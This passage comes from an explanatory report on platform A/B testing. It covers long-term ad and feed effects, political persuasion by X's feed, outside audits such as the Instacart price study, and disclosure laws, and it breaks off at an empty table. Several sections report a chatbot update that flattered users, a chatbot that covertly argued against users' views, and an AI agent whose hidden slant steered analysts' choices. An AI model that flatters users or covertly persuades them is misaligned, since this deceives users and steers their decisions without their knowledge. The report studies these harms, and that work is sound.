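The test measured both how much people used the chatbot and which answers they said they liked when asked directly. But someone with a business plan may prefer the answer that calls it brilliant and still not want an adviser who calls every plan brilliant. She can't easily tell whether the chatbot praises every plan, because she sees only her own conversations. Side-by-side comparisons measure what people like in a single answer, so they don't detect a habit of flattery, which is visible only across many answers.

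OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to block a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests look good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Those volunteers would know they were testing a model, but the company did not promise to tell users when they were part of an ordinary A/B test.

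### What longer tests reveal

Short tests can also mislead a company about its own interests. Suppose a search engine shows 100 advertisements and gets 5 clicks. In a two-week test, it raises the number to 120 and people click on 4.8% of them, so clicks rise to 5.76, a gain of 15%. The company adopts the change on the strength of that result. Over the next few months, people learn that the extra advertisements are poor and start ignoring them. If they now click on only 4% of the 120, the company gets 4.8 clicks, fewer than it had at the start.

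Google's search advertising team measured this kind of learning, which it calls ads blindness. Running a test for months doesn't work well, because the new advertisements also affect clicks directly. That direct effect shifts with the season and with other updates, and even small shifts can hide the slow change in people's habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show both groups the same advertisements once the test ends. Any remaining difference must come from what each group had become used to.

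The other solution lets the team track the change as it happens. Each day, the team shows the new version to a different random group of people who nearly always see the old one, and compares them with people who have had the new version for weeks. Both groups see the same advertisements that day, so if the second group clicks less, its members have learned to click less from using the new version.

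*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people's willingness to click on advertisements depended on the quality of those they had already seen or clicked. It measured an advertisement's quality by its relevance and the quality of the page it linked to. People's willingness to click moved towards a new level over about three months, quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2011 Google changed its advertising auction to take this effect into account. It also cut the number of advertisements on mobile search by about half over two years, which was good for both users and the business.

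Effects on how often people return also appear slowly. According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from people in the industry, a change in how a social network ranks posts can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect grows along a curve like Google's, only 28% of it is visible after two weeks, and 88% after three months. A team hoping to detect an eventual rise of 0.2 percentage points would see a rise of less than 0.06 points after two weeks, and would need about 13 times as many users to detect it as to detect the full rise. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024) notes that many experiments run for days or weeks because firms want quick results, and that many firms call a test "long-run" merely because its result is statistically significant.

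Better content often does better in longer tests. Many of the industry participants in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) had found that posts with high quality scores get less engagement, but they generally believed that ranking by quality keeps people on a platform for longer. *Evaluating for the long term* describes how Facebook tested this by removing some quality measures, most importantly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After two years, these users were less active than others. The evidence is valuable, but Facebook had to give these users a worse feed for two years to get it.

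Notifications can work the same way. A system that sends the notifications people are most likely to click will send many to people who were about to open the app anyway. Instagram's engineers estimated how much difference each notification would make and sent it only where the difference was large. According to Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, they sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Facebook has also filtered its notifications to show only relevant ones.

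These cases show that companies sometimes work against users by mistake, and that a longer test can correct it. But longer tests help only where unhappy users eventually leave or stop clicking. Someone may open an app every night for years and wish she didn't, and a freelancer may stay on a labour platform she dislikes because her ratings are there. Long-term use would look healthy in both cases. When StubHub hid its fees until checkout, its customers became slightly more likely to keep using the site.

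A company can directly measure whether a feed is good for people. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, using a browser extension that participants had agreed to install. The researchers tracked engagement and surveyed participants about polarization, mental health and political knowledge. They reduced polarization without lowering engagement. The experiment also shows that researchers can test changes to a feed on people who have given informed consent.

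### How far a feed changes opinions

The clearest evidence that a ranking algorithm can change political opinions comes from X, formerly Twitter. In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned users to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The 4,965 Americans who finished the study knew which feed they had, so the experiment measures the effect of the feed, not of concealing it.

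About a quarter of participants had been using the newest-first feed. Those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party loyalties didn't measurably change. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions among people who had been using it.

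The algorithm showed people somewhat more conservative posts (17.1% of the feed, compared with 14.6%) and far fewer from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%). People who switched to it also began following more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching it off had so little effect, since people kept seeing the accounts they had found through it. But people who choose a newest-first feed may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, such as wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. The change in opinions seemed to come almost entirely from Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to be sure.

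If that explanation is right, three earlier experiments may have underestimated the effects of feeds, because each removed or reduced something people had already lived with for years. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a newest-first one and found no effect on political attitudes. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes two related experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One reduced posts from like-minded sources and the other reduced reshared posts, but neither made people's opinions less polarised.

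Political opinions are hard to move by other means too. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) summarises research finding that about 140 political advertisements on Facebook or Instagram barely changed anyone's attitudes, and that contact from campaigns had, on average, no detectable effect on how people voted. Facebook's messages about voting in 2010 had a small but measurable effect, adding votes equal to about 0.6% of the number of people who saw them. The emotion study's effect was even smaller, about one word in a thousand.

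### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot, which can argue with people directly, could secretly change their views. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary one and then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

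The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. The table compares these results with those from X, in standard deviations. The comparison is only rough because the results concern different opinions.

| Change | Duration | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Switching X's algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | 0.12 |
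| Switching X's algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 7 weeks | 0.02, indistinguishable from zero |
| Covert arguments from a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 8 weeks | 0.034 |
| Open persuasion by a chatbot (Velez and colleagues) | 1 conversation | 0.36 |

Timing may explain some of the gap, because the effect of a conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, about 8 would remain, which is still far more than 1.

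The open conversation gave the chatbot more chances to argue than the covert version did, because it was entirely about economic policy, which people rarely ask a chatbot about. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that openness makes persuasion stronger. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation. Its experiments used an AI to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling them beforehand that it would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. The effect depended on whether the AI could offer facts and counterarguments. A warning that a chatbot is biased might weaken persuasion more than a warning that it will argue.

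Covert influence can be much stronger when people have no settled view and the AI is helping with the task it influences. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 data analysis specialists to recommend a policy with help from an AI agent. For each of four analysis decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and participants didn't know this. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

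These people were choosing between two reasonable options, and a choice like that is easier to influence than a political conviction. Many decisions on platforms are more like theirs. Shoppers seldom have a firm opinion about which concert seat to buy, and StubHub raised spending by almost 21% by changing when they saw the fee. The small effects on political opinion therefore give little reassurance about tests of prices, subscriptions or advice.

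### What an average can hide

A shift of 1 percentage point means one more person in 100 gives a different answer. If 100 million people used a chatbot with the same covert slant, that would be a million people, enough to turn 50.5% support for a policy into 49.5%. A survey answer is not a vote. Rival campaigns often cancel each other out, but a platform that slanted its product in one direction for everyone might face no rival with the same reach.

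Velez and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion. A chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation, so they think experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. That is reasonable for political persuasion through ordinary use, but their estimate of the covert effect is less precise than it looks. By the rule of thumb from the first section, an experiment needs about 14,000 people per group to detect a shift of 0.034 standard deviations (16 ÷ 0.034²). Adjusting for each person's earlier opinion lowers that number, but an experiment with 3,160 people in three groups would probably still be too small to reliably distinguish such a shift from none, though it is easily large enough to rule out a covert effect as large as the open one.

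As with the emotion study, the average can't show whether everyone changed slightly or a few people changed a lot. It can also hide changes in opposite directions, since the 1-point shift could come from 6% of people changing their minds one way and 5% the other. Researchers can look for these differences by comparing groups of users, such as teenagers and adults, but only if they know which groups to compare and have enough people in each.

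Rare harms are the hardest to find. Suppose one ChatGPT user in 10,000 had made a serious mistake because the flattering model encouraged it. That would be 50,000 people out of 500 million, but only ten in an A/B test with 100,000 people on the new model, and their thumbs-up ratings would probably have counted in the model's favour. A company would have to look for such cases deliberately, for example by having people read a sample of conversations about health or money.

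Even if a change's true average effect in a test is zero, it could still be harmful once everybody has it. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that when researchers change the feed for a few people, what those people see still depends largely on everyone else, who has the normal algorithm. If a platform changed the feed for all its users, writers would adapt to whatever it rewarded, and even a newest-first feed would fill up with different posts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) studies this with a model and compares its results with those of the X experiment. In that experiment, a newest-first feed made no difference to how individuals felt about the other party, but the paper finds that such a feed would still make the debate as a whole less segregated.

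### Why the size of an effect doesn't settle whether it was wrong

A company that secretly had its chatbot argue against users' opinions would wrong them even if it persuaded almost nobody, because it would have tried to steer them without their knowledge. People who think that users must consent, or that a platform shouldn't have such power, can object without showing that the attempt had any effect.

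A large effect can also be harmless. The open conversations changed opinions more than ten times as much as the covert arguments did, but people knew what the chatbot was doing and could argue back or stop. If its claims were accurate, many of them may have had good reason to change their minds. Few people would object to a test that persuaded half of a company's users to choose stronger passwords, even though its effect would be huge.

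The size of an effect helps show how much harm a wrong has done and which practices to deal with first. A regulator with few staff could reasonably investigate hidden fees before covert political arguments. But a company can't excuse a secret attempt to influence people by pointing out afterwards that it barely worked, since the company ran the test to find out how well the attempt would work.

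## What outsiders can find out about the tests

Most of what the public knows about particular tests comes from the companies that ran them or from documents that surfaced in lawsuits. Outsiders can also attempt an external audit, an examination of a platform's conduct by someone the platform doesn't control. Auditors can sometimes discover that a test exists and what its versions look like, but it is much harder to learn why the company ran the test or what the company found.

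### Why tests are hard to detect

Each user sees only one version, so she can notice a test only by comparing screens with someone else. Even then, the screens may differ for another reason, such as one person having a newer phone or the company gradually releasing an update it has already decided to keep.

The company's servers usually choose the version and send only the finished page to a user's phone or browser. An outsider can't work out which group an account is in without knowing both the test's name and how the software scrambles it with the account number to assign groups.

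Personalisation can look like testing, as with YouTube's thumbnails. An auditor can try to tell them apart by comparing users who are as similar as possible. If these users still see different versions, random assignment is the more likely explanation. If the version depends on age or past purchases, the site is probably personalising. A company can also do both, for example by testing a discount only on new customers.

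Small test groups are easy to miss. If 10% of users have a different version, an auditor needs about 30 randomly chosen people for a 95% chance of including at least one who has it. For a group of 1% she needs about 300, and for a group of 0.1%, like the one in the earlier backtest example, about 3,000. She also has to recognise the difference, which is hard if the test only changes the order of posts in a feed.

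The company keeps the metric and the result private. Someone who has seen both versions of a page still doesn't know which is the control, or whether the company is counting purchases or complaints. If everyone later gets one version, it probably won the test, but an outsider can't tell by how much.

According to *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026), outsiders have trouble changing a closed platform, observing what happens on it, and knowing how its systems produce what they observe. Platforms can therefore run experiments all the time, often for narrow commercial purposes, while independent researchers struggle to run any.

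### Reading tests in a website's code

Some websites have revealed their tests by accident. Optimizely sells testing software that sites add to their pages. For years this software ran in the visitor's browser, so every browser received a list of the site's experiments, the versions in each, and the kinds of visitors the site wanted to include.

Reisman's *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes how Princeton researchers collected these lists in January 2016 with a program that visited the 100,000 most popular websites. They found 3,306 sites using Optimizely, with about 51,000 experiments in total. The New York Times, for instance, had tested the headline "Turkey's Prime Minister Quits in Rift With President" against "Premier to Quit Amid Turkey's Authoritarian Turn", which sounds more critical. Two charities had tested different default donation amounts.

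The number of experiments is only a rough guide to how much testing went on. Some entries were repairs to broken links, which developers made through Optimizely because they found it a quick way to change a page, and others had names like "delete me". But the program visited only home pages, so it missed any tests that sites ran elsewhere.

Outsiders could sometimes guess a test's purpose from the lists. The software company Connectify had labelled visitors from eight countries, including the US and Australia, as coming from "Countries that are Likely to Pay". A fitness-tracker site had singled out six internet addresses whose users had spent more than $1,000, and tested whether to show visitors from those addresses a "learn more" or a "buy now" button. But the lists didn't include results, and a label like Connectify's tells outsiders more about how the company saw its visitors than about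 what it wanted to learn from the test.

The researchers also built a browser extension that warned users when a page used Optimizely and highlighted the parts that might be under test. On the New York Times site, users could point at a headline to see the alternatives. So it was technically easy to tell users about these tests as they happened. The newspaper's own privacy policy did not suggest that it tested headlines.

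Jiang, Martin and Wilson (2019) also read test configurations in websites' code for *Who's the Guinea Pig?*, a study of live tests. This approach works only while companies leave the configurations exposed. In *Experiments, growth engineering, and the perils of not disguising your API routes*, JonLuca (2019) looked at the private addresses from which several large companies' websites fetched their settings. Some returned a huge list of all the tests the company was running. When JonLuca signed in to the ride-hailing service Lyft, the site sent back roughly 180,000 characters of test settings. Within about four months of the first blog post, a few of the companies had stopped exposing their test settings.

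The code a website sends to browsers is a good source for tests of headlines and buttons on ordinary websites. It is a poor source for tests of a social network's ranking algorithm, because a company that assigns versions on its own servers doesn't have to send the browser a list of its tests.

### Comparing prices on Instacart

Auditors can also detect a test without seeing any code, by having many people look at the same thing at once. In September 2025 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups did this with Instacart, which delivers groceries from other companies' shops. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five sessions covering three Safeway and two Target stores. In four of them, volunteers joined a video call, chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets and took screenshots of the prices without completing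 the purchase.

437 people submitted prices, but many had chosen the wrong size of a product or left items out, so the investigators analysed the results of 193. They found that 74% of the products had more than one price. The gap between the lowest and highest price for these products averaged 13% and reached 23%. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. At a Safeway in Seattle, the whole basket cost $114.34 for some people and $123.93 for others.

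Several details suggest that Instacart was running a test and not guessing what each shopper would pay. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same prices on every item. To rule out location as the cause, the fifth session brought volunteers together in a conference room near a Safeway, and the prices still varied. The investigators also found no meaningful link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income.

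That last finding is weaker than it sounds. By the rule of thumb from the first section, if half of the 193 people had some characteristic and half didn't, the sample could reliably detect a price difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but smaller differences could easily go unnoticed. The volunteers also weren't typical shoppers, since many were members of Consumer Reports and all could manage a video call and a shopping app at the same time.

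Instacart removed much of the remaining doubt by confirming that ten retailers used it to run short, randomised price tests. It said the tests used no personal data, though the makers of packaged goods may use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts. It also said most customers saw the standard price. The screenshots can't confirm or refute this, because they don't show which price was standard. In Seattle, 62% of volunteers saw the highest of four prices for a box of crackers. If that was the standard price, most volunteers saw the normal price and the rest saw a discount, but if the standard price was lower, most saw a markup.

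Target, however, said that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a charge for its own costs. It said that it had been working out how large the charge should be and that the tests at Target had ended. Without these statements, the investigators could have measured the prices at Target but would not have known who was setting them or why.

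The purpose of the wider programme was easier to discover, because Instacart sells price testing to shops and has to tell them what it does. It acquired the technology by buying Eversight in 2022, and claims the software can raise a store's sales by 1% to 3%. On its website, Instacart told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and called the price changes negligible. The investigators calculated that the differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year, which is roughly the gap between always getting the most expensive basket and always getting the cheapest. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the investigators couldn't show whether anyone stayed in an expensive group for long.

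After the investigation appeared in December, Instacart told CBS (2025) that the tests were not dynamic pricing, since prices never changed in real time. According to Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025), the report drew widespread criticism and several responses from members of Congress, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Instacart said on 22 December that it would no longer show customers different prices for the same product from the same store at the same time (Fortune, *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay*, 2025).

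Volunteers who took screenshots helped to end a large testing programme without learning what any of its tests had found. Groceries suit this method unusually well because everyone can look up the same box of crackers and record its price. Social media feeds, however, already differ so much from person to person that comparing them would reveal very little about a test.

### Test accounts and browser extensions

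Auditors can remove some of those differences by using a program to create many accounts with identical histories and behaviour. The program records what each account sees, and if the accounts fall into two clear groups, the platform may be testing something. With 100 such accounts, about ten would end up in a control group of 10%, the size of TikTok's backtest, but probably none would end up in a control group of 0.1%.

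Auditors have mostly used such accounts to study personalisation, which requires them to make the accounts differ. *Fairness and Privacy Violations in Black-Box Personalization Systems* presents AdFisher, a tool for doing this.

 

AdFisher lets outside auditors run randomised experiments on a website's software. Auditors using it found evidence of gender discrimination in job advertisements on Google's advertising system. They also found that people who had visited websites about substance abuse got advertisements for rehabilitation centres, and that Google's own transparency tool didn't properly account for this.

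The Wall Street Journal's automated TikTok accounts worked in a similar way, but they couldn't be used to find a control group because differences between accounts with different interests would hide any difference between the versions being tested.

Automated accounts also lack real people's long histories. According to Discover, a researcher studying online prices wanted "real people with real cookies and real history", and asked volunteers to install a browser extension and donate their data. In *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, Hannak, Soeller and colleagues examined whether shopping sites varied their products and prices from user to user. Before publishing, they sent their findings to the companies, including the travel site Orbitz. They revised the paper to address the replies, according to the project's page at Northeastern University. This is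 a sensible precaution because a company can point out an innocent explanation that outsiders could not have known.

Extensions can also change what people see without the platform's permission, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. But they can only rearrange posts that the platform has already sent to the browser. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that this makes it easier to move a post down than to move a better one up. Website updates can also break extensions, and people willing to install one may not be typical users.

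Such experiments can estimate how a change to a feed affects people, but they don't show which changes the platform has tried. If an auditor uses accounts that post or send messages, the people who respond may not know that they are in a study, so the auditor could also be running an undisclosed experiment.

### Access by permission

Researchers can avoid most of these technical problems if the company gives them access. In the best-known case, Meta worked with outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Their experiments included the test of the newest-first feed, which had no measurable effect on people's political attitudes.

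Facebook (2020) promised safeguards that ordinary A/B tests lack. Participants would give explicit, informed consent. The researchers would write down their plans and hypotheses in advance and publish their findings in open-access journals. The company would release data with names removed so others could check the analysis. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, would observe the project and comment publicly on it.

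Meta and outside academics divided control of the 2020 election studies. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the academics Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led the outside team and chose its other 15 members. Meta said it had no power to restrict the findings, but it was closely involved in choosing the questions, methods and design. The academics said they had the final say over the papers' conclusions. But according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*, Meta held all the data and gave the academics only certain kinds.

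Wagner judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical, but he didn't think other companies and universities should copy the arrangement. He called it "independence by permission", a phrase he discusses in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He also thought Meta's interests might have affected the order of the work. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports his account that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The first results get the most attention, so a company can influence public debate through the order of publication without changing any data.

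In 2023 Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of its platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that academics who produced the studies disagreed with the company's interpretation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) also quotes Wagner's observation that removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge.

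In 2024 Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in a letter to *Science* that Meta had changed its ranking algorithm while the study was running. The comparison between the groups is still valid for those months, because both lived through the same election and the control group had whatever algorithm Meta was then using. But the result may not hold for the algorithm Meta uses at other times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that untrustworthy sources normally make up 10% of the ranked feed and 6% of a newest-first feed, and that an emergency change cuts the ranked figure to 5%. In an experiment run during the emergency, ranking would slightly reduce the share of untrustworthy news, although it normally increases it.

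A company could also release its records publicly, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether it ran the tests properly. The researchers who published Upworthy's headline tests had interviewed its engineers, read the code that assigned visitors and run simulations. A scholar later noticed that some tests had groups of unexpected sizes. Upworthy Research Archive (2024) reports possible problems with 22% of the tests, but no material change to any published finding. The unexpected group sizes may mean that assignment wasn't truly random, but the data can't show whether it was.

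### Experiments on open networks

Some newer social networks let outsiders replace parts of the service. On Bluesky, which looks much like X, anyone can build an alternative app, a feed with its own ranking algorithm, or a service that puts warning labels on posts. Users keep the same account and contacts whichever of these they use. *Paper Skygest* describes one such feed, which shows academic papers. Researchers run it, and Bluesky users have adopted it for their own purposes.

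Condom-Tibau and colleagues propose using this openness for experiments. Their example would test whether warning labels stop people from sharing misinformation. The researchers would build a service to label suspect posts, and a modified copy of Bluesky's app to show those labels only to the treatment group. They would explain the study and ask for consent before anyone installed the app. Bluesky's public data would show what participants posted and liked, while the app would record what they read or scrolled past.

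The app would only pretend to repost misinformation, so participants wouldn't spread it, and it would hide their new posts from people who hadn't agreed to take part. These precautions protect other people but make the network less realistic, since a participant whose friends never reply may behave differently. If the researchers recruit through advertisements, many participants may also be new to Bluesky. Condom-Tibau and colleagues acknowledge that the approach removes the need for a company's permission but not the need for technical skill, and many research groups can't build and maintain the software.

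Such an experiment could show whether labels work on Bluesky's users, but Facebook's users might respond differently. It also wouldn't reveal whether Facebook had tested the same labels or what the results were. The table shows what outsiders can learn about a company's own tests with each method, without the company's help.

| Method | Assignment | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a website's code | Often, if the test runs in the browser | Sometimes, from the names of tests and audiences | No |
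| Comparing prices at the same time | Partly: who saw which price, but not which was standard | Not from the prices alone | No |
| Test accounts | Partly, if the groups are large and the versions clearly differ | No | No |
| Browser extensions | Partly, for people who install them | No | No, but researchers can estimate the effect of a similar change |
| Partnership with the company | No | No | No |
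| Experiments on open networks | No | No | No, but researchers can estimate the effect of a similar change |

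## What disclosure rules require and could require

Outsiders can rarely learn why a company ran a test or what it found unless the company tells them. Several governments have tried to require disclosure, but to different audiences. Minnesota wants platforms to inform the public, while the European Union lets approved researchers request data. A bill in the US Congress would have required companies to notify users, and a settlement between Meta and most US states relies on an auditor.

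### Minnesota's public list of experiments

Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, requires social media platforms to describe on their websites every product experiment they have run on 1,000 or more users. According to the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), a platform must describe each version it tested and report how that version affected how much people viewed or engaged with content that users had called high or low quality, content that did or didn't fit their stated preferences, and content that broke the platform's rules.

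The threshold of 1,000 users excludes few useful tests. By the rule of thumb from the first section, a test with 500 people in each group can reliably detect only changes of about 9 percentage points or more in the share of users who return the next day, and companies usually look for much smaller changes.

However, the rule doesn't require a platform to explain why it ran a test, name the metric it used, report the effect on time spent or revenue, or tell any user which version she had. If TikTok had published its backtest under this rule, readers would have learned that some users were on the old algorithm and whether those users watched more rule-breaking videos. They might not have learned that TikTok was measuring daily active users. Most of the videos that TikTok's staff flagged in Chase Nasca's feed didn't break its rules, so the published results could have looked reassuring.

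The act took effect on 1 July 2025, according to a note in the Minnesota Legislature's *325M.30 Citation*. NetChoice (2025), the trade group that also defended Meta in the D.C. case, had sued to block it the day before. The group argues that the act violates free speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and demands data from far beyond Minnesota. Its page on the case lists the complaint but no ruling. Filing a lawsuit doesn't suspend a law, so platforms have to comply unless a court blocks the act. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138* amended the same section in 2026. It keeps the clause on experiments and, from July 2027, also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

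Another Minnesota bill may address backtests more directly. The legislative tracker MinneSlate (2026) lists "holdout disclosure" and "independent audit" among the bill's subjects, and a holdout is the control group in a backtest. The bill went to a House committee in March 2026.

### The European Union's access for researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain in their terms of service the main factors that determine what they recommend, and how users can change them. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. A user can therefore find out that watch time affects her feed, but not that she is in a test that gives it more weight.

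These very large platforms must assess every year how their services, including their recommendation algorithms, contribute to risks such as harm to children, mental health or elections. They must also do so before releasing any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, whether or not they test it first. This requirement avoids a problem that Meyer's argument raises for many disclosure rules, which is that a company that must report experiments but not untested changes has a reason to stop experimenting and rely on hunches.

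The companies must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish both the audit report and the risk assessment, though they may remove confidential material. They must also explain how they test their algorithms if regulators ask. The European Commission, which enforces these rules for the largest platforms, is also examining designs that companies often refine through testing. In July 2026 it made preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

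Researchers can also request internal data. They apply to a national regulator and must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need the data they request. They must also make their findings freely available. If the regulator approves the request, it sends it to the platform. The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

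In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act with detailed rules for these requests, which have applied since that October. One of its recitals lists the results of A/B tests among the data researchers may ask for. Recitals are introductory passages that guide how people interpret the rules but create no rights of their own. The example refers to tests of new features before release, so a platform might dispute a request about a backtest, which happens afterwards. But the list only gives examples, so a researcher could reply that a backtest is just as relevant.

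Other limits matter more. The research must concern risks in the EU, so this right would have been little help with TikTok's test on Americans. Researchers also have to describe the data they want before they have seen it. The delegated act requires platforms to publish an overview of their data, but they can describe a type of data without listing every test. A researcher who didn't know about a particular backtest would have to ask for all tests of a feature over some period, and the platform could call that disproportionate.

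Some platforms have resisted simpler requests. Another part of the Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing that access. A company has even more reason to resist sharing test results, which could help someone sue it.

### The DETOUR Act

US senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced the Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) Act in 2019. They reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but none of these bills became law. The original bill would have barred online services with more than 100 million users from dividing people into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each person's informed consent.

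Every 90 days, a company would also have had to tell users about any experiments on them meant to increase engagement or purchases, and give the public a similar account. A review board at the company would have had the power to approve, change or reject behavioural research. The company would have had to register the board's members with the Federal Trade Commission, along with their pay and any conflicts of interest. Facebook, by contrast, declined to name the five employees who reviewed its research in 2016.

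The bill's main weakness was its broad definition of an experiment, which covered the study of any observable actions. Read literally, it required consent for a test of button colours, because clicking a button is an observable action. Grimmelmann and Henry, who also wanted consent and a strong review board, avoided this problem by separating routine product tests from riskier research.

The bill would have required companies to tell users that they had been in an engagement test, but not what the test found. The Minnesota act requires companies to disclose some results, but it doesn't require them to tell users which group they were in.

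### The auditor in Meta's settlement

Dozens of US states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to hook teenagers while misleading the public about the risks. Meta denied this but settled in August 2026, days into a trial. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, Bansal and Hendrix (2026) count 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia. The agreement lists 51 because it leaves out Texas, according to PPC Land.

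Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices had until late October to choose an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) promises the auditor "expansive access". This covers Meta's staff, systems, internal documents and raw data, where relevant to whether Meta is carrying out the agreement. Meta can withhold confidential legal advice if it describes what it has withheld and why. This exception could be important because Meta has already claimed the same protection for documents about its research on harm to teenagers.

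The auditor will write five annual reports. Meta has 30 days to comment on a draft of each. If the final report identifies a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, and the auditor must approve the plan. The auditor's other recommendations are "non-binding", as Bansal and Hendrix point out, though the auditor can take concerns directly to the attorneys general.

The public will get only a summary of each report, without confidential or proprietary material. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social media, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the actual data. Meta has also announced an independent research foundation and would share data with it from users who agree. According to PPC Land, the settlement doesn't mention the foundation, so the states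 can't use the agreement to make Meta create it.

The settlement doesn't appear to restrict experiments directly. The *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), in which both sides asked the court to approve the settlement, lists the main terms as time limits, age checks, tools for parents and payments. But some of the terms make certain tests difficult. For example, Meta must maintain measures that interrupt repeated exposure to content that is harmful mainly in large amounts, including posts about living with emotional distress. TikTok withheld a similar safeguard in its backtest. If Meta withheld this one from a tenth of teenagers in the states that signed, it would have trouble showing that it had complied, and the auditor could find the test in the data.

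Meta also must not make false or misleading claims about how well its safety features for teenagers work. A placebo test like the one New York alleges would probably break this rule. But the auditor doesn't check compliance with it, and only the states can enforce it, after giving Meta 30 days' notice.

The auditor's job is to check the protections in the agreement, and an ordinary test of advertisements on adults would normally fall outside that job. Teenagers will be able to avoid many ranking tests by choosing a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow.

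TikTok's settlement with Alabama contains similar limits for teenagers but weaker oversight. *Alabama caps TikTok teens at two hours a day* (Rijo, 2026) reports that TikTok will certify the accuracy of its own age estimates unless at least 40 attorneys general sign equivalent terms, in which case an independent auditor will take over. The main terms cover time limits, notifications, feeds and age estimation, but none restricts experiments in general.

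### Notice, register, review or audit

Laws could require four main kinds of disclosure: notices to users, a public register of tests, independent review before a test begins, and a confidential audit. The table shows who would learn what from each kind, and which moral complaint each best addresses.

| Design | Assignment | Purpose | Result | Complaint it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
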